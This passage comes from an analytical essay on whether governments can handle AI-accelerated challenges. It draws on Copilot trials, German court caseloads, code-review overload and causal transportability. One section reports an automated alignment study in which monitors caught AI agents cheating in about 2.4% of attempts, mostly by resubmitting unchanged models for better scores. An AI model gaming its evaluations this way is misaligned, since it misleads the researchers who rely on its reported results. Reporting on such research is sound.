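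It is hard to say whether AI forecasts have improved any government's decisions. Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government, but that shows only that officials were interested.

### Time saved in government offices

Three British government trials that began in autumn 2024 tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. In the largest, 20,000 staff in 12 organisations saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports that 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved 19 minutes a day, and that 73% of them said the quality of their work had improved.

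Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes. Even if staff spent all of it on new challenges, the gain would be tiny compared with the tenfold rise in load from a tenfold speed-up.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) defined time savings more carefully. The department issued 1,000 licences, about 30% of them to staff chosen at random, so that volunteers would not dominate the results. For a week, users recorded how long each task took and guessed how long it would have taken without Copilot. If someone discarded the output, or did a task only because Copilot was available, the analysts counted the time as lost.

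Copilot users in one department kept diaries that showed small time savings on most tasks, especially writing, though scheduling meetings and generating images took longer than before. The evaluation found no evidence that these savings made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any difference. Only 32% of users returned a diary, so the time savings are also uncertain.

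The diaries recorded 1,424 uses. Of these, 234 were for transcribing or summarising meetings and only 45 were for summarising research, so the trial is weak evidence of whether AI can pull together the science on a new danger. It also didn't test whether anyone made better decisions. All three trials used software that is now two years old, and current models would probably save more time. But even if a department halved the time it spends on emails, it might not settle on policies any faster.

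### Automated research on AI's own faults

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an August 2026 study in which AI agents took on a whole problem. The study covered ten ways AI models misbehave, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, or complying with a disguised harmful request.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. A method's score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that it closed across three to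 five tests. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so five agents would pass the best human idea for about $128, while one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. (The $4 does not include the chips used for training.)

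Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents, unlike the people, could see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The study is stronger evidence that AI can cheaply try a very large number of fixes than that its ideas are better than people's.

The study also offers a little evidence on how well AI can synthesise research. When the agents worked on flattery, they closed 29.4% of the gap with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference might not replicate.

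Whether today's AI can correct the faults of its successors matters more for keeping up with rising capability. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the unfinished model had already received some of its safety training, and both scores cover only the ten faults.

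Monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Usually, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. The monitors detected no cheating in the winning methods.

All of this depended on having reliable tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much research on AI safety has none, so automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. The warning applies even more to public policy, because nobody can test 150 versions of a law on the rights of AI systems and keep the one with the highest score.

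### The case for optimism

Unlike earlier drivers of change, AI can already do some of the analysis that its own progress makes necessary, and the supply of this labour could grow very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running AI falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a ministry that can afford 100 AI analysts this year could afford 10,000 of the same quality in two years. By comparison, the average load in the earlier example of twelve challenges rises only tenfold, from 0.6 to 6.

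AI's help would also tend to arrive when people need it. If AI advances faster than expected, the challenges and the tools for handling them both come early. A war or epidemic that comes earlier than expected doesn't bring such tools with it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, for example, that AI diplomats could look at both governments' secrets, work out a deal, and then retain only the terms. That could help governments reach agreements that now fail because neither side wants to reveal its position.

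A minister might, however, do better with a few excellent AI advisers than with thousands of mediocre ones. In the summer forecasting contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while the ten best scored −0.26.

Useful tools may also not exist when they are needed, because companies first build what they can sell. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025, summarised on Forethought's *Our research* page), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore argue for speeding up the development of AI tools that improve people's judgment, help groups find and pursue shared goals, or target specific dangers. Funders and governments could help by collecting the right data, making the tools easier to adopt and setting aside computing power to develop them.

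MacAskill and Moorhouse would start with officials' own use of AI. When they wrote in 2025, civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose training staff and changing the rules that limit access before a crisis. They also suggest that governments agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because each advance might otherwise seem too modest to act on.

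Most of these proposals are untested. The best evidence that such tools can improve judgment comes from an experiment they cite, in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The experiment measured a change in people's beliefs, which none of the office trials did, but correcting a false belief is easier than advising a cabinet on a question with no agreed answer.

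### Which challenges can wait for better AI

If AI help will become so plentiful, working on some challenges now may be a waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They point out that a larger manual search for new drugs today has limited value if AI will soon transform drug discovery. They would also mostly leave atom-by-atom manufacturing and technology for altering people's preferences until later, because both will probably come late in an intelligence explosion.

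Other challenges may come before AI can help with them. For example, AI might help a small group seize a country before it can help everyone else stop them. Better AI would not fix this afterwards, because the new rulers would control it.

The best chance to deal with a second group of challenges comes early, even though the challenges themselves may come late. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Rivals may also find it easier to share power before they know who will win. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but it has no reason to share them once it has won.

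This last argument has a gap, because a winner with no reason to make the bargain also has little reason to keep one made earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make such promises credible. The space agreement's long life also gives only mixed support for acting early, because rules on digital minds written now, while nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, could be wrong and last just as long.

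The third group takes years of preparation whatever AI can do. Governments need time to negotiate treaties and build institutions, and officials need time to learn a subject. In a possible example from December 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that the US government and eight technology companies had urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist quantum computers). Mowshowitz thought the situation was still too unclear to assess. But organisations have to replace encryption in a vast number of programs and devices, and even a perfect tool that arrives later can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already copied.

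Sometimes governments can postpone a challenge instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that people can first use better AI to think about who should own the stars.

### Help that comes six months early or six months late

Suppose criminals get an AI system that can attack the software running power stations. Until the utilities repair that software, there is a 5% chance each month of a serious blackout. Repairs take 24 months without AI, but only four with an AI tool that finds the flaws and writes the fixes. Most of those four months go to testing and installation.

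If the repair tool arrives six months before the attack tool, the utilities finish two months before the danger begins, which removes the risk entirely. If it arrives six months after, and they have made no useful progress in the meantime, they finish ten months into the period of danger. By then the chance of at least one blackout is about 40%. With no repair tool, the chance would be 71% over the 24 months.

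Timing also affects the number of challenges open at once. Suppose three challenges arrive each year for four years, and all follow this pattern. By Little's law, an average of one is open at a time if help comes early, 2.5 if it comes late, and six if it never comes. A government that can handle three at once would be overloaded about 2% of the time with early help and 24% of the time with late help.

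Faster AI progress changes both cases. If everything that depends on AI capability happens twice as fast, the two tools still arrive in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from six months to three, while testing and installation still take four. The utilities that got the tool early now finish a month too late. Those that got it late finish after seven months instead of ten, which reduces their risk of a blackout to about 30%.

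In the faster case, the utilities could finish on time if they got the repair tool one month sooner or cut testing and installation from four months to three. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that getting help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful.

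## What limits the gain in capacity

If only some steps in a sequence get faster, the others soon take up most of the time. Computer designers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. In the blackout example, an AI tool cut repairs from 24 months to four, and most of those four months went to testing and installation.

### Amdahl's law applied to decisions

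Let h be the share of handling time that goes to human deliberation, and N the number of times faster AI does everything else. The whole response is then faster by a factor of:

$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{N}}$$

If h is 30% and N is 20, then S is 1/(0.3 + 0.035), or about 3. A response that used to take two years now takes eight months. In the earlier example of twelve challenges in four years, the average load falls from 6 to about 2, which is still above the 0.6 when the same challenges arrived over forty years.

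| Human share of handling time | Load if AI does the rest 20 times faster | Load if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Cutting the human share from 30% to 20% helps more than making AI infinitely fast. With AI that is 20 times faster, the load would return to 0.6 only if deliberation took up no more than about 5% of the original two years, or roughly five weeks.

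Nobody has measured the human share, and for contested decisions it could be far above 30%. The AI safety testing bill in Congress, for example, was quick to draft but still had no vote after five months. If reaching agreement takes 80% of the handling time, the same AI would only reduce the load from 6 to about 4.9.

The table also assumes that officials can deliberate on several challenges at once. If deliberation has a 30% share, it takes about seven months per challenge. A cabinet that could consider only one challenge at a time would settle six or seven of the twelve in four years, however fast AI did the rest of the work.

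*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people share with AI. In its model, AI can't speed up the part of the work that is new enough to require human thought, no matter how many agents people use. People can still use the agents to get through more routine work in the same time. That helps less with AI-driven challenges, because many of them would be new to the officials in charge.

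The same limit could slow the arrival of challenges. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a shortage of human labour could hold back AI progress if AI helps with only some parts of research. But an AI company can reorganise its research to need fewer people, and a legislature can't do without its legislators, so the limit will probably hold back governments more than AI companies.

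### Which human steps could go faster

Some human steps take time because of their purpose. An election campaign lets voters hear the candidates and change their minds, and a government chosen by a simulation of the voters would have no legitimacy. A treaty needs the consent of every country that signs it. People come to trust a new regulator by watching how it behaves, which can take years. AI might help people prepare for these steps, but it can't replace them.

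Other steps are slow because of habits, purchasing rules or missing equipment. Germany's social courts, which rule on unemployment benefits, pensions and health insurance, have both kinds of step. Bindra's *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*, for the broadcaster ZDF, reports that a human must by law give every judgment. The courts also can't use AI to summarise long filings, because the available systems don't run inside the courts and many cases contain confidential medical data, according to UA.News' *Germany’s social courts see surge in filings, some linked to AI*. A secure internal tool would solve that problem, and the state of Baden-Württemberg plans to test one in selected courts next year.

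Some steps are harder to classify as necessary or unnecessary. Julia Pfeffer, a social court judge in the state of Hesse, says that judges must read the files themselves to check the claims in them (WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen*). Relying on an AI summary would save many hours, but the judge would then know only what the summary included. Removing even an unnecessary step can require a new law, so governments would have to start well before they need the extra speed.

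### AI-generated demand on government

AI can also make more work for officials by helping the public write to them. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for cases where AI had helped cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strained a service. They used AI models to search 12 countries and found 84 potential cases in 11 of them. In 87% of these, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text and did the rest of the process by hand.

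A case was included only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the 2,288 services considered met all three conditions. Officials themselves attributed the change to AI in 58 of the 84 cases included.

These conditions don't establish causation, and the paper contains no causal claims. Only 25 cases had figures for several years, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But officials in different countries read similar news about AI and may have chosen the same explanation, which makes this argument weaker than it seems.

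Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI. The national increase was much smaller, at about 14% for ordinary lawsuits and urgent applications combined. WNOZ reports that ordinary lawsuits rose by 10%, to more than 263,500, and urgent applications by 47%, to almost 40,000. The rise then accelerated. In Lower Saxony, urgent applications more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from 1,495 to 3,083, according to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026).

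AI is a likely cause of the increase, because these courts rarely charge fees and don't require a lawyer. A spokesman for the state social court in Berlin, which has 28% more cases this year, told Deutsche Welle that tighter benefit sanctions may also have contributed (Último Segundo's *Processos gerados por IA inundam tribunais na Alemanha* (2026)). But the government introduced those sanctions in 2026, so they can't explain the jump in urgent applications the year before.

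The courts also had some room to absorb more work. In North Rhine-Westphalia, people filed 66,308 lawsuits in 2025, well below the 89,384 of 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court linked its surge in urgent cases to AI, but it still cut its average case length from 14.8 months to 13.65. That may not last. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, says in taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* that urgent cases take priority, so ordinary cases now wait longer.

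Courts in the United States show a similar pattern. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. TechSpot reports that the share in which someone had no lawyer rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. These cases generated 158% more court records in their first 180 days than the average before AI. The study had not been peer reviewed when Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) covered it in May. According to The Decoder, government agencies are often the defendants in such cases and can't expand their staff to match the increase.

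Tomlinson and Meers (2026) point out in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* that a rising caseload can mean more people have access to justice. Fuchsloch describes a claimant whom 25 lawyers had turned down. She says that some people who use AI win extra benefits or avoid a cut, though most don't.

An appeal over unemployment benefit takes up staff and money, even though it isn't the kind of challenge that AI progress might create. AI-written text has also reached public consultations on new policies, including Japan's energy plan. If extra submissions and the work of checking them added 50% to the work at every step of the twelve challenges, each challenge would take a year instead of eight months, and the load would rise from 2 to 3. The chance of four or more being open at a given moment would rise from 14% to 35%.

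### Stopping the flood, and what it costs

Schmitz and colleagues think governments can stop most floods, because they have controlled earlier surges in demand with fees, identity checks, limits on the number of requests, and in-person appointments. Most of these measures are quick to introduce. Governments had already added such barriers in 14 of the 84 cases. In Japan, for example, officials blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a consultation.

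Barriers also keep out people with genuine claims, especially those who are poor or bad with computers. Some German ministers want to charge 15 euros for an urgent application. VdK, an association that advises people on benefits, strongly opposes the fee because many applicants depend on welfare. It would prefer online forms with clear questions and a length limit. Unlike fees, a length limit would also help with enormous AI-written filings, such as the 800-page one that the social court in Potsdam received.

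The alternative is to increase capacity. Governments had introduced AI tools in 21 of the cases, mostly to help with one step, such as spotting fake medical certificates. Redesigning a whole service can take years, so a government that waits for the surge will probably have to use barriers. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend finding the most exposed services now, adding digital identity checks to them, and working out which responses are legal. They didn't measure how well any response worked, so their optimism rests mainly on earlier surges, when software was worse at imitating people and requests were therefore easier to block.

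### More output than people can review

AI can produce work faster than colleagues can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company and their 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

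The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

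People reviewed more changes in total than before, but the number of changes nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. This could mean much of the earlier review had been unnecessary. But those measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and the findings come from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools.

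AI code review doesn't seem to remove the pressure on people. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of code. The survey can't establish cause and effect, and its interviews suggest that overloaded teams may be the ones that turn to AI review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers on publicly available AI projects were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even on changes with no sign of AI use. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, although better code would also need fewer comments.

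A ministry could have the same problem if AI gave it ten well-argued policy options a day and it still had only three people able to judge them. It could keep up by approving options without much thought. Handling time would then appear to fall, but a careless approval might not be an adequate response.

### Over-reliance on AI advice

Busy officials have good reasons to accept AI advice, which makes it easy to accept too much. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes how AI tools sort incoming cases, summarise long documents and propose actions with plausible reasons. Managers who are short of time may start to adopt these proposals routinely, so that decision support becomes "delegated judgement". This account is theoretical and doesn't show how often officials do this.

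The clearest recent examples of over-reliance on AI come from the public. AI-written filings in the German courts often cite nonexistent rulings, which the claimants evidently hadn't checked. Fuchsloch says that when such a claim fails, claimants get angry with the court instead of doubting the AI, and then ask the AI what to do next. Their over-reliance therefore also creates further demand.

Evidence about professionals is harder to interpret. The software reviewers who approved changes without comment may have read them carefully and found nothing wrong. In the study of flooding, the human reviewer followed the AI's recommendation in 2,182 of 2,210 cases, but most of those recommendations were to drop a service from a very broad list, so they may have been easy to agree with. A better test would put deliberate errors into AI briefings and count how many of them officials noticed.

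### Dependence on the same few models

If many ministries and companies use the same model, its failures affect all of them at once. Suppose a model is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Adding a second, equally reliable supplier would cut the time with no model available to less than an hour a year if the two failed independently. If a tenth of their failures had a shared cause, such as an outage at a data centre they both used, that time would be about ten hours.

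Backup suppliers are a cheap and effective protection against outages. They are less effective against errors that several models share, which are also harder to notice than outages. If six ministries ask the same model about a new pathogen and all get the same wrong answer, their agreement will look like confirmation.

Governments might also lose access to a model for weeks or months, just when they most needed it. AI companies paused some of their training after the break-ins of 2026, and a worse incident could lead a company or a regulator to withdraw a model that governments were already using. Unlike a drought, a major AI-driven cyberattack could lead to the suspension of the model that officials were using to help repair the damage.

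There is little evidence on how exposed governments are. Schmitz and colleagues list dependence on a single provider as a risk of using AI to process requests, but they don't measure it. The danger also depends on whether staff can still do the work themselves. A ministry could go back to its old methods during a suspension if it had used AI to save time, but not if it had used AI to replace most of its analysts.

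### Who gets the help

AI won't increase everyone's capacity equally. A person who can't afford a lawyer gains a great deal from a free chatbot, which narrows the gap between that person and a government department. Large companies can use more expensive systems, so the gap between them and their regulators could grow.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that regulators are already at a disadvantage against well-funded companies, and that better technology on the companies' side makes this worse. Even if a campaign sends a US agency a million copies of the same comment on a proposed rule, the agency's lawyers will concentrate on the industry's detailed technical submissions, because these indicate what the industry would argue in court. With AI, a company could produce many more of these submissions, and the agency would have to answer them.

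Governments are trying to catch up, and by spring 2026 US agencies had reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. It is hard to tell from that number whether the people writing a difficult rule had a system as good as the industry's. Unequal access could matter even more in an emergency, because the AI companies that officials needed to regulate would also have the best models and the most staff who knew how to use them.

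### Does AI cause cognitive overload?

Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that societies have to reduce cognitive overload before they can deal with the larger risks of advanced AI. He defines this overload as a state in which individuals, institutions and governments face so much information and complexity that they can no longer make sound decisions. AI contributes by spreading false information, threatening jobs and raising unsettling questions about what makes people special. Overloaded governments then regulate AI less, which lets companies add to the overload.

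The feedback loop is plausible, and it would be especially dangerous during an intelligence explosion. It also fits officials' complaints that they can't keep up. But the paper offers no new data and leaves the development of a measure of overload to future research. It also counts so many things as overload, from political polarisation to a loss of meaning, that almost any failure to regulate AI could seem to confirm the feedback loop. Lobbying and honest disagreement also delay laws, and they would continue even if legislators had less to read.

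Lahlou's claim that overload "paralyzes institutions" is too strong for the evidence so far. The social court in Duisburg received a surge of urgent cases in 2025 and still reduced the average time a case took. Lahlou himself argues that AI is forcing societies to confront questions about fairness and inequality that they had long put off, which a paralysed society could hardly do. He also accepts that AI could relieve overload by filtering information and helping large groups find points of agreement.

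A narrower claim is easier to defend, which is that people can give careful attention to only so many decisions and handle the rest quickly or not at all. At the software company, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while the workload doubled. That looks more like a fixed supply of attention than a collapse. If attention is fixed, choosing which decisions receive it matters more as the load rises.

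## How far evidence about past overload applies

The reviewers at the software company seemed to have a fixed supply of attention. Whether the same is true of ministers facing AI-driven challenges is a question of *transfer*, the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. A finding transfers only if the mechanism that produced it also operates in the new setting. This is harder to judge for AI than for most causes of overload, because AI could change how a ministry reads, drafts and forecasts as well as add to its work. An epidemic, by comparison, gives a health ministry more to do but does little to change how it performs those tasks.

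### What has to stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out the conditions under which researchers can carry a causal result from one population to another, a property they call *transportability*. In their example, researchers have tested a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers only need to adjust for age:

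$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The left side is the chance of outcome y in New York if everyone gets treatment x. The right side is the chance measured in Los Angeles at each age z, multiplied by the share of New Yorkers of that age and added up over all ages. Suppose the treatment cures 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 30% of patients in Los Angeles are older, it cures 16% overall. If 60% of patients in New York are older, it should cure 22% there.

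The calculation relies on an assumption about causes that the available data may not be able to confirm. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a diagram of the mechanisms involved and mark each one that might differ between the two places. Researchers have to defend the assumption that every unmarked mechanism is the same in both. If they have to mark every mechanism, they can't use results from one place to draw conclusions about the other.

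Adjusting for the wrong variable can also mislead. If the Los Angeles study had recorded language skills instead of age, people with the same skills might differ in age between the two cities and so respond differently to the treatment. Staff numbers have a similar weakness as a measure of a government's capacity. In the 1970s, a ministry with more analysts could usually examine more proposals. With AI, a small ministry might examine more than a large one, so a historical finding about staff numbers might no longer apply even if the finding about analysis still did.

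### When people change their behaviour

Lucas raised a related problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976. Economists were using statistical models of past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. But people's decisions about saving, investment and wage demands depend partly on what they expect, and a new policy can change their expectations. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. A government that keeps inflation high to create jobs may still fail, because workers and firms will come to expect higher prices and set wages accordingly. Economists call this objection the *Lucas critique*.

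Lucas also argued that a model can be good at short-term forecasts and still be no use for judging a new policy. A rule of thumb based on 2020–23 might therefore predict a ministry's workload next year quite well, yet fail during an intelligence explosion.

Officials would adapt to AI too. Once they knew that one person can produce a thousand different letters in an afternoon, they would stop treating a thousand letters as a sign of widespread concern. Any historical link between the number of letters and the speed of the government's response would weaken.

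How much such adaptation matters is an empirical question. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) simulated an economy in which people looked ahead and the central bank changed its policy about as much as the US Federal Reserve had in previous decades. A simple model based only on past data remained surprisingly stable, so the Lucas critique, though correct in principle, made little practical difference. An earlier simulation by another economist found significant shifts, but Rudebusch considers its model less realistic.

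Rudebusch's result is a good reason not to discard historical evidence just because people adapt. But the result depends partly on how large the policy changes were, and AI could change officials' work far more than a new interest-rate policy changes a household's saving.

### The extrapolator's circle

One could check whether the mechanism is the same in the new setting, but knowing that the two cases are similar enough may require already knowing much of what one wanted to infer. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem as the *extrapolator's circle*.

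Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of free insecticide-treated bed nets. Nets that reduce malaria in one region will do so in another only if people there sleep under them instead of, say, fishing with them. The surest way to find out is to hand out nets in the second region and count the infections, but that would make the results from the first region unnecessary.

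Steel's solution is to compare the two cases only at a late stage that every effect has to pass through. His example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould that causes cancer in animals. If researchers know that the poison's effects reach the last step before cancer in both animals and people, they don't have to trace every earlier step in people.

Public decisions have a similar bottleneck, because most major ones must pass through a few ministers or a legislature. If AI leaves that stage largely unchanged, evidence about past overload there remains useful even if all the earlier stages have changed.

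Khosrowi points out that the aflatoxin researchers had an advantage, because people had already been exposed to the poison and some had developed cancer. When nobody in the target population has experienced a change, researchers can learn very little from that population's data about how it would respond. Nobody has experienced an intelligence explosion, so current uses of AI in government can show how officials handle modest help with modest loads, but not how they would handle far more of both.

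### Five findings about overload

Research on cabinets and legislatures finds that leaders can give serious attention to only a few issues at once. In the 1970s, political scientists such as Anthony King argued that governments had become overloaded because people expected them to solve more problems than they could handle. In 2020–23, a pandemic, a war and high inflation put pressure on the same budgets and institutions in quick succession.

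Urgent threats can also displace slower ones. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that 25 million children missed routine vaccine doses in 2021, partly because Covid-19 had disrupted health services. The public also gets tired. Surveys during the pandemic found that people in many countries kept less distance from others as the months passed, although mask-wearing rose.

The last column of the table is a judgment about how much weight each finding should keep when AI is both the source of the challenges and a tool for handling them, because nobody has tested the findings in that situation.

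| Finding | Mechanism | What AI changes | Likely effect on overload | Weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders can attend to only a few issues | A few people must make the decisions in a fixed number of hours | Summaries improve, but there are more proposals to judge | Little relief | High |
| Governments were overloaded in the 1970s | Demands on government grow faster than its ability to meet them | Staff work gets cheaper, and so do claims and complaints | Could go either way | Low |
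| The shocks of 2020–23 strained governments | One shock uses up money, supplies and staff needed for the next | Analysis gets cheaper, but hospital beds and loans don't | Relief for analysts only | Medium |
| Urgent threats displace slow ones | Deadlines and visible harm determine what people work on | AI can keep working on slow problems, but brings more urgent ones | Relief for staff, more pressure on leaders | High for leaders, low for staff |
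| The public gets tired | People grow weary of costly precautions and repeated warnings | Faster remedies shorten precautions, but more alarms are likely | Could go either way | Medium |

The 1970s overload thesis deserves the least weight, partly because it predicted even the following decade poorly. Some writers feared that Western democracies were becoming ungovernable, but in the 1980s inflation fell and those democracies continued to function. The thesis also depended on what voters expected of government, and AI could make those expectations easier or harder to meet. Very rapid growth might let governments meet more demands, while mass unemployment would create new ones.

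The years 2020–23 are more useful because one part of the response, vaccine development, was exceptionally fast. The first Covid-19 vaccines were in use within a year of the first reported cases, but at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. This fits Amdahl's law, because the remaining delay was in manufacturing, buying and delivering the vaccines. The period is weaker evidence about how often AI-driven challenges would overlap, because its main shocks had separate causes.

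Public fatigue matters only for some challenges. A government responding to an engineered virus might need millions of people to stay at home for months, while a government trying to get software in power stations repaired would mainly need a few companies to cooperate. Even in the pandemic, fatigue affected demanding precautions more than easy ones, so the pandemic is not evidence that people stop cooperating with everything after a certain number of crises.

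### Too few analysts or too little attention

A government can be overloaded because it has too few staff and too little information to work out its options, or because its leaders have too little time to read the options they are given. AI can help much more with a shortage of analysis than with a shortage of leaders' time.

Pearl and Bareinboim show how researchers can sometimes reuse a finding when an intermediate step has changed. They measure that step again in the new setting and keep the rest of the old result if it still holds. Suppose an overloaded cabinet in the past received full briefings on 40% of its decisions. It made mistakes in 10% of those decisions and in 30% of the others, or 22% overall. If AI provided full briefings on 90% of decisions and nothing else changed, the overall mistake rate would fall to 12%.

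However, the 10% figure came from a cabinet that had time to read its briefings. If ministers have time to read briefings for only half of their decisions, the extra briefings are wasted and ministers make mistakes in 20% of decisions. AI has then more than doubled the number of briefings but cut mistakes by only about a tenth. A prediction of 22% that ignored AI would be much closer than a prediction of 12% based on the number of briefings. If ministers had plenty of time and had lacked only analysts, the prediction based on briefings would be closer.

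Historical accounts often make it hard to tell whether a delay came from a shortage of staff or of ministers' attention. The EU's small AI safety unit may well need more staff. Ministers who learn of a well-analysed problem only after it becomes a crisis may need fewer other issues to deal with. Other delays, such as Parliament's in extending the vote, came mainly from opposition to the change, so they are poor evidence of how many problems a government can handle.

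### What the historical record leaves out

The evidence discussed so far comes from only six multi-crisis periods: the 1640s, industrial Britain, the years around the First World War, the 1970s, 2008–09 and 2020–23. These differ in almost every respect. None ended in a permanent worldwide catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that such periods are safe. If each had carried an independent 10% chance of one, there would still have been a 53% chance that all six passed without one.

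*Survivorship* also skews the record, because historians tend to study the cases that lasted long enough to leave evidence. Suppose twenty governments go through similar periods of overload. Five collapse and lose their archives, nine cope well, and six survive but cope badly. A historian who relies on surviving archives would find that 60% of governments coped well, when the true figure is 45%. A historian who starts from a list of disasters could make the opposite mistake, because the list would contain only the eleven governments that collapsed or coped badly.

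Survivorship bias is complete for the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to study a crisis that killed everyone. Historians will therefore always find that humanity survived, whether past risks were small or large.

No past case combines many challenges with comparable speed. The Cuban missile crisis and the flash crash of 2010 were fast, but each was a single crisis. Industrial Britain faced several challenges at once, but over decades. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that officials once spent days sifting information and debating policies, but that the time for decisions is shrinking as the amount of information grows. That trend makes recent cases somewhat more relevant, though their pace still falls far short of a century of change in a decade.

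Extending a trend so far beyond the observed cases is risky because overload can start suddenly. An office that can settle ten cases a week will keep up if nine arrive, but if eleven arrive each week, its backlog will grow by one case a week. Years of experience with nine cases a week would give little idea of what happens at eleven.

Much of the evidence also comes from people who were responding to the crises. Robert Kennedy's belief that a shorter deadline would have led to a riskier decision comes from his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the historian Sheldon Stern argues that the tapes show Robert taking a more aggressive position than the memoir suggests. This is a reason to be careful with a participant's memory, though it doesn't refute his point about time.

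Officials may also prefer to blame a failure on overload rather than on bad judgment. And if nobody noticed a challenge at the time, there will be no record of officials discussing it. Records can therefore exaggerate overload in some cases and miss its worst effects in others.

### Two opposite mistakes

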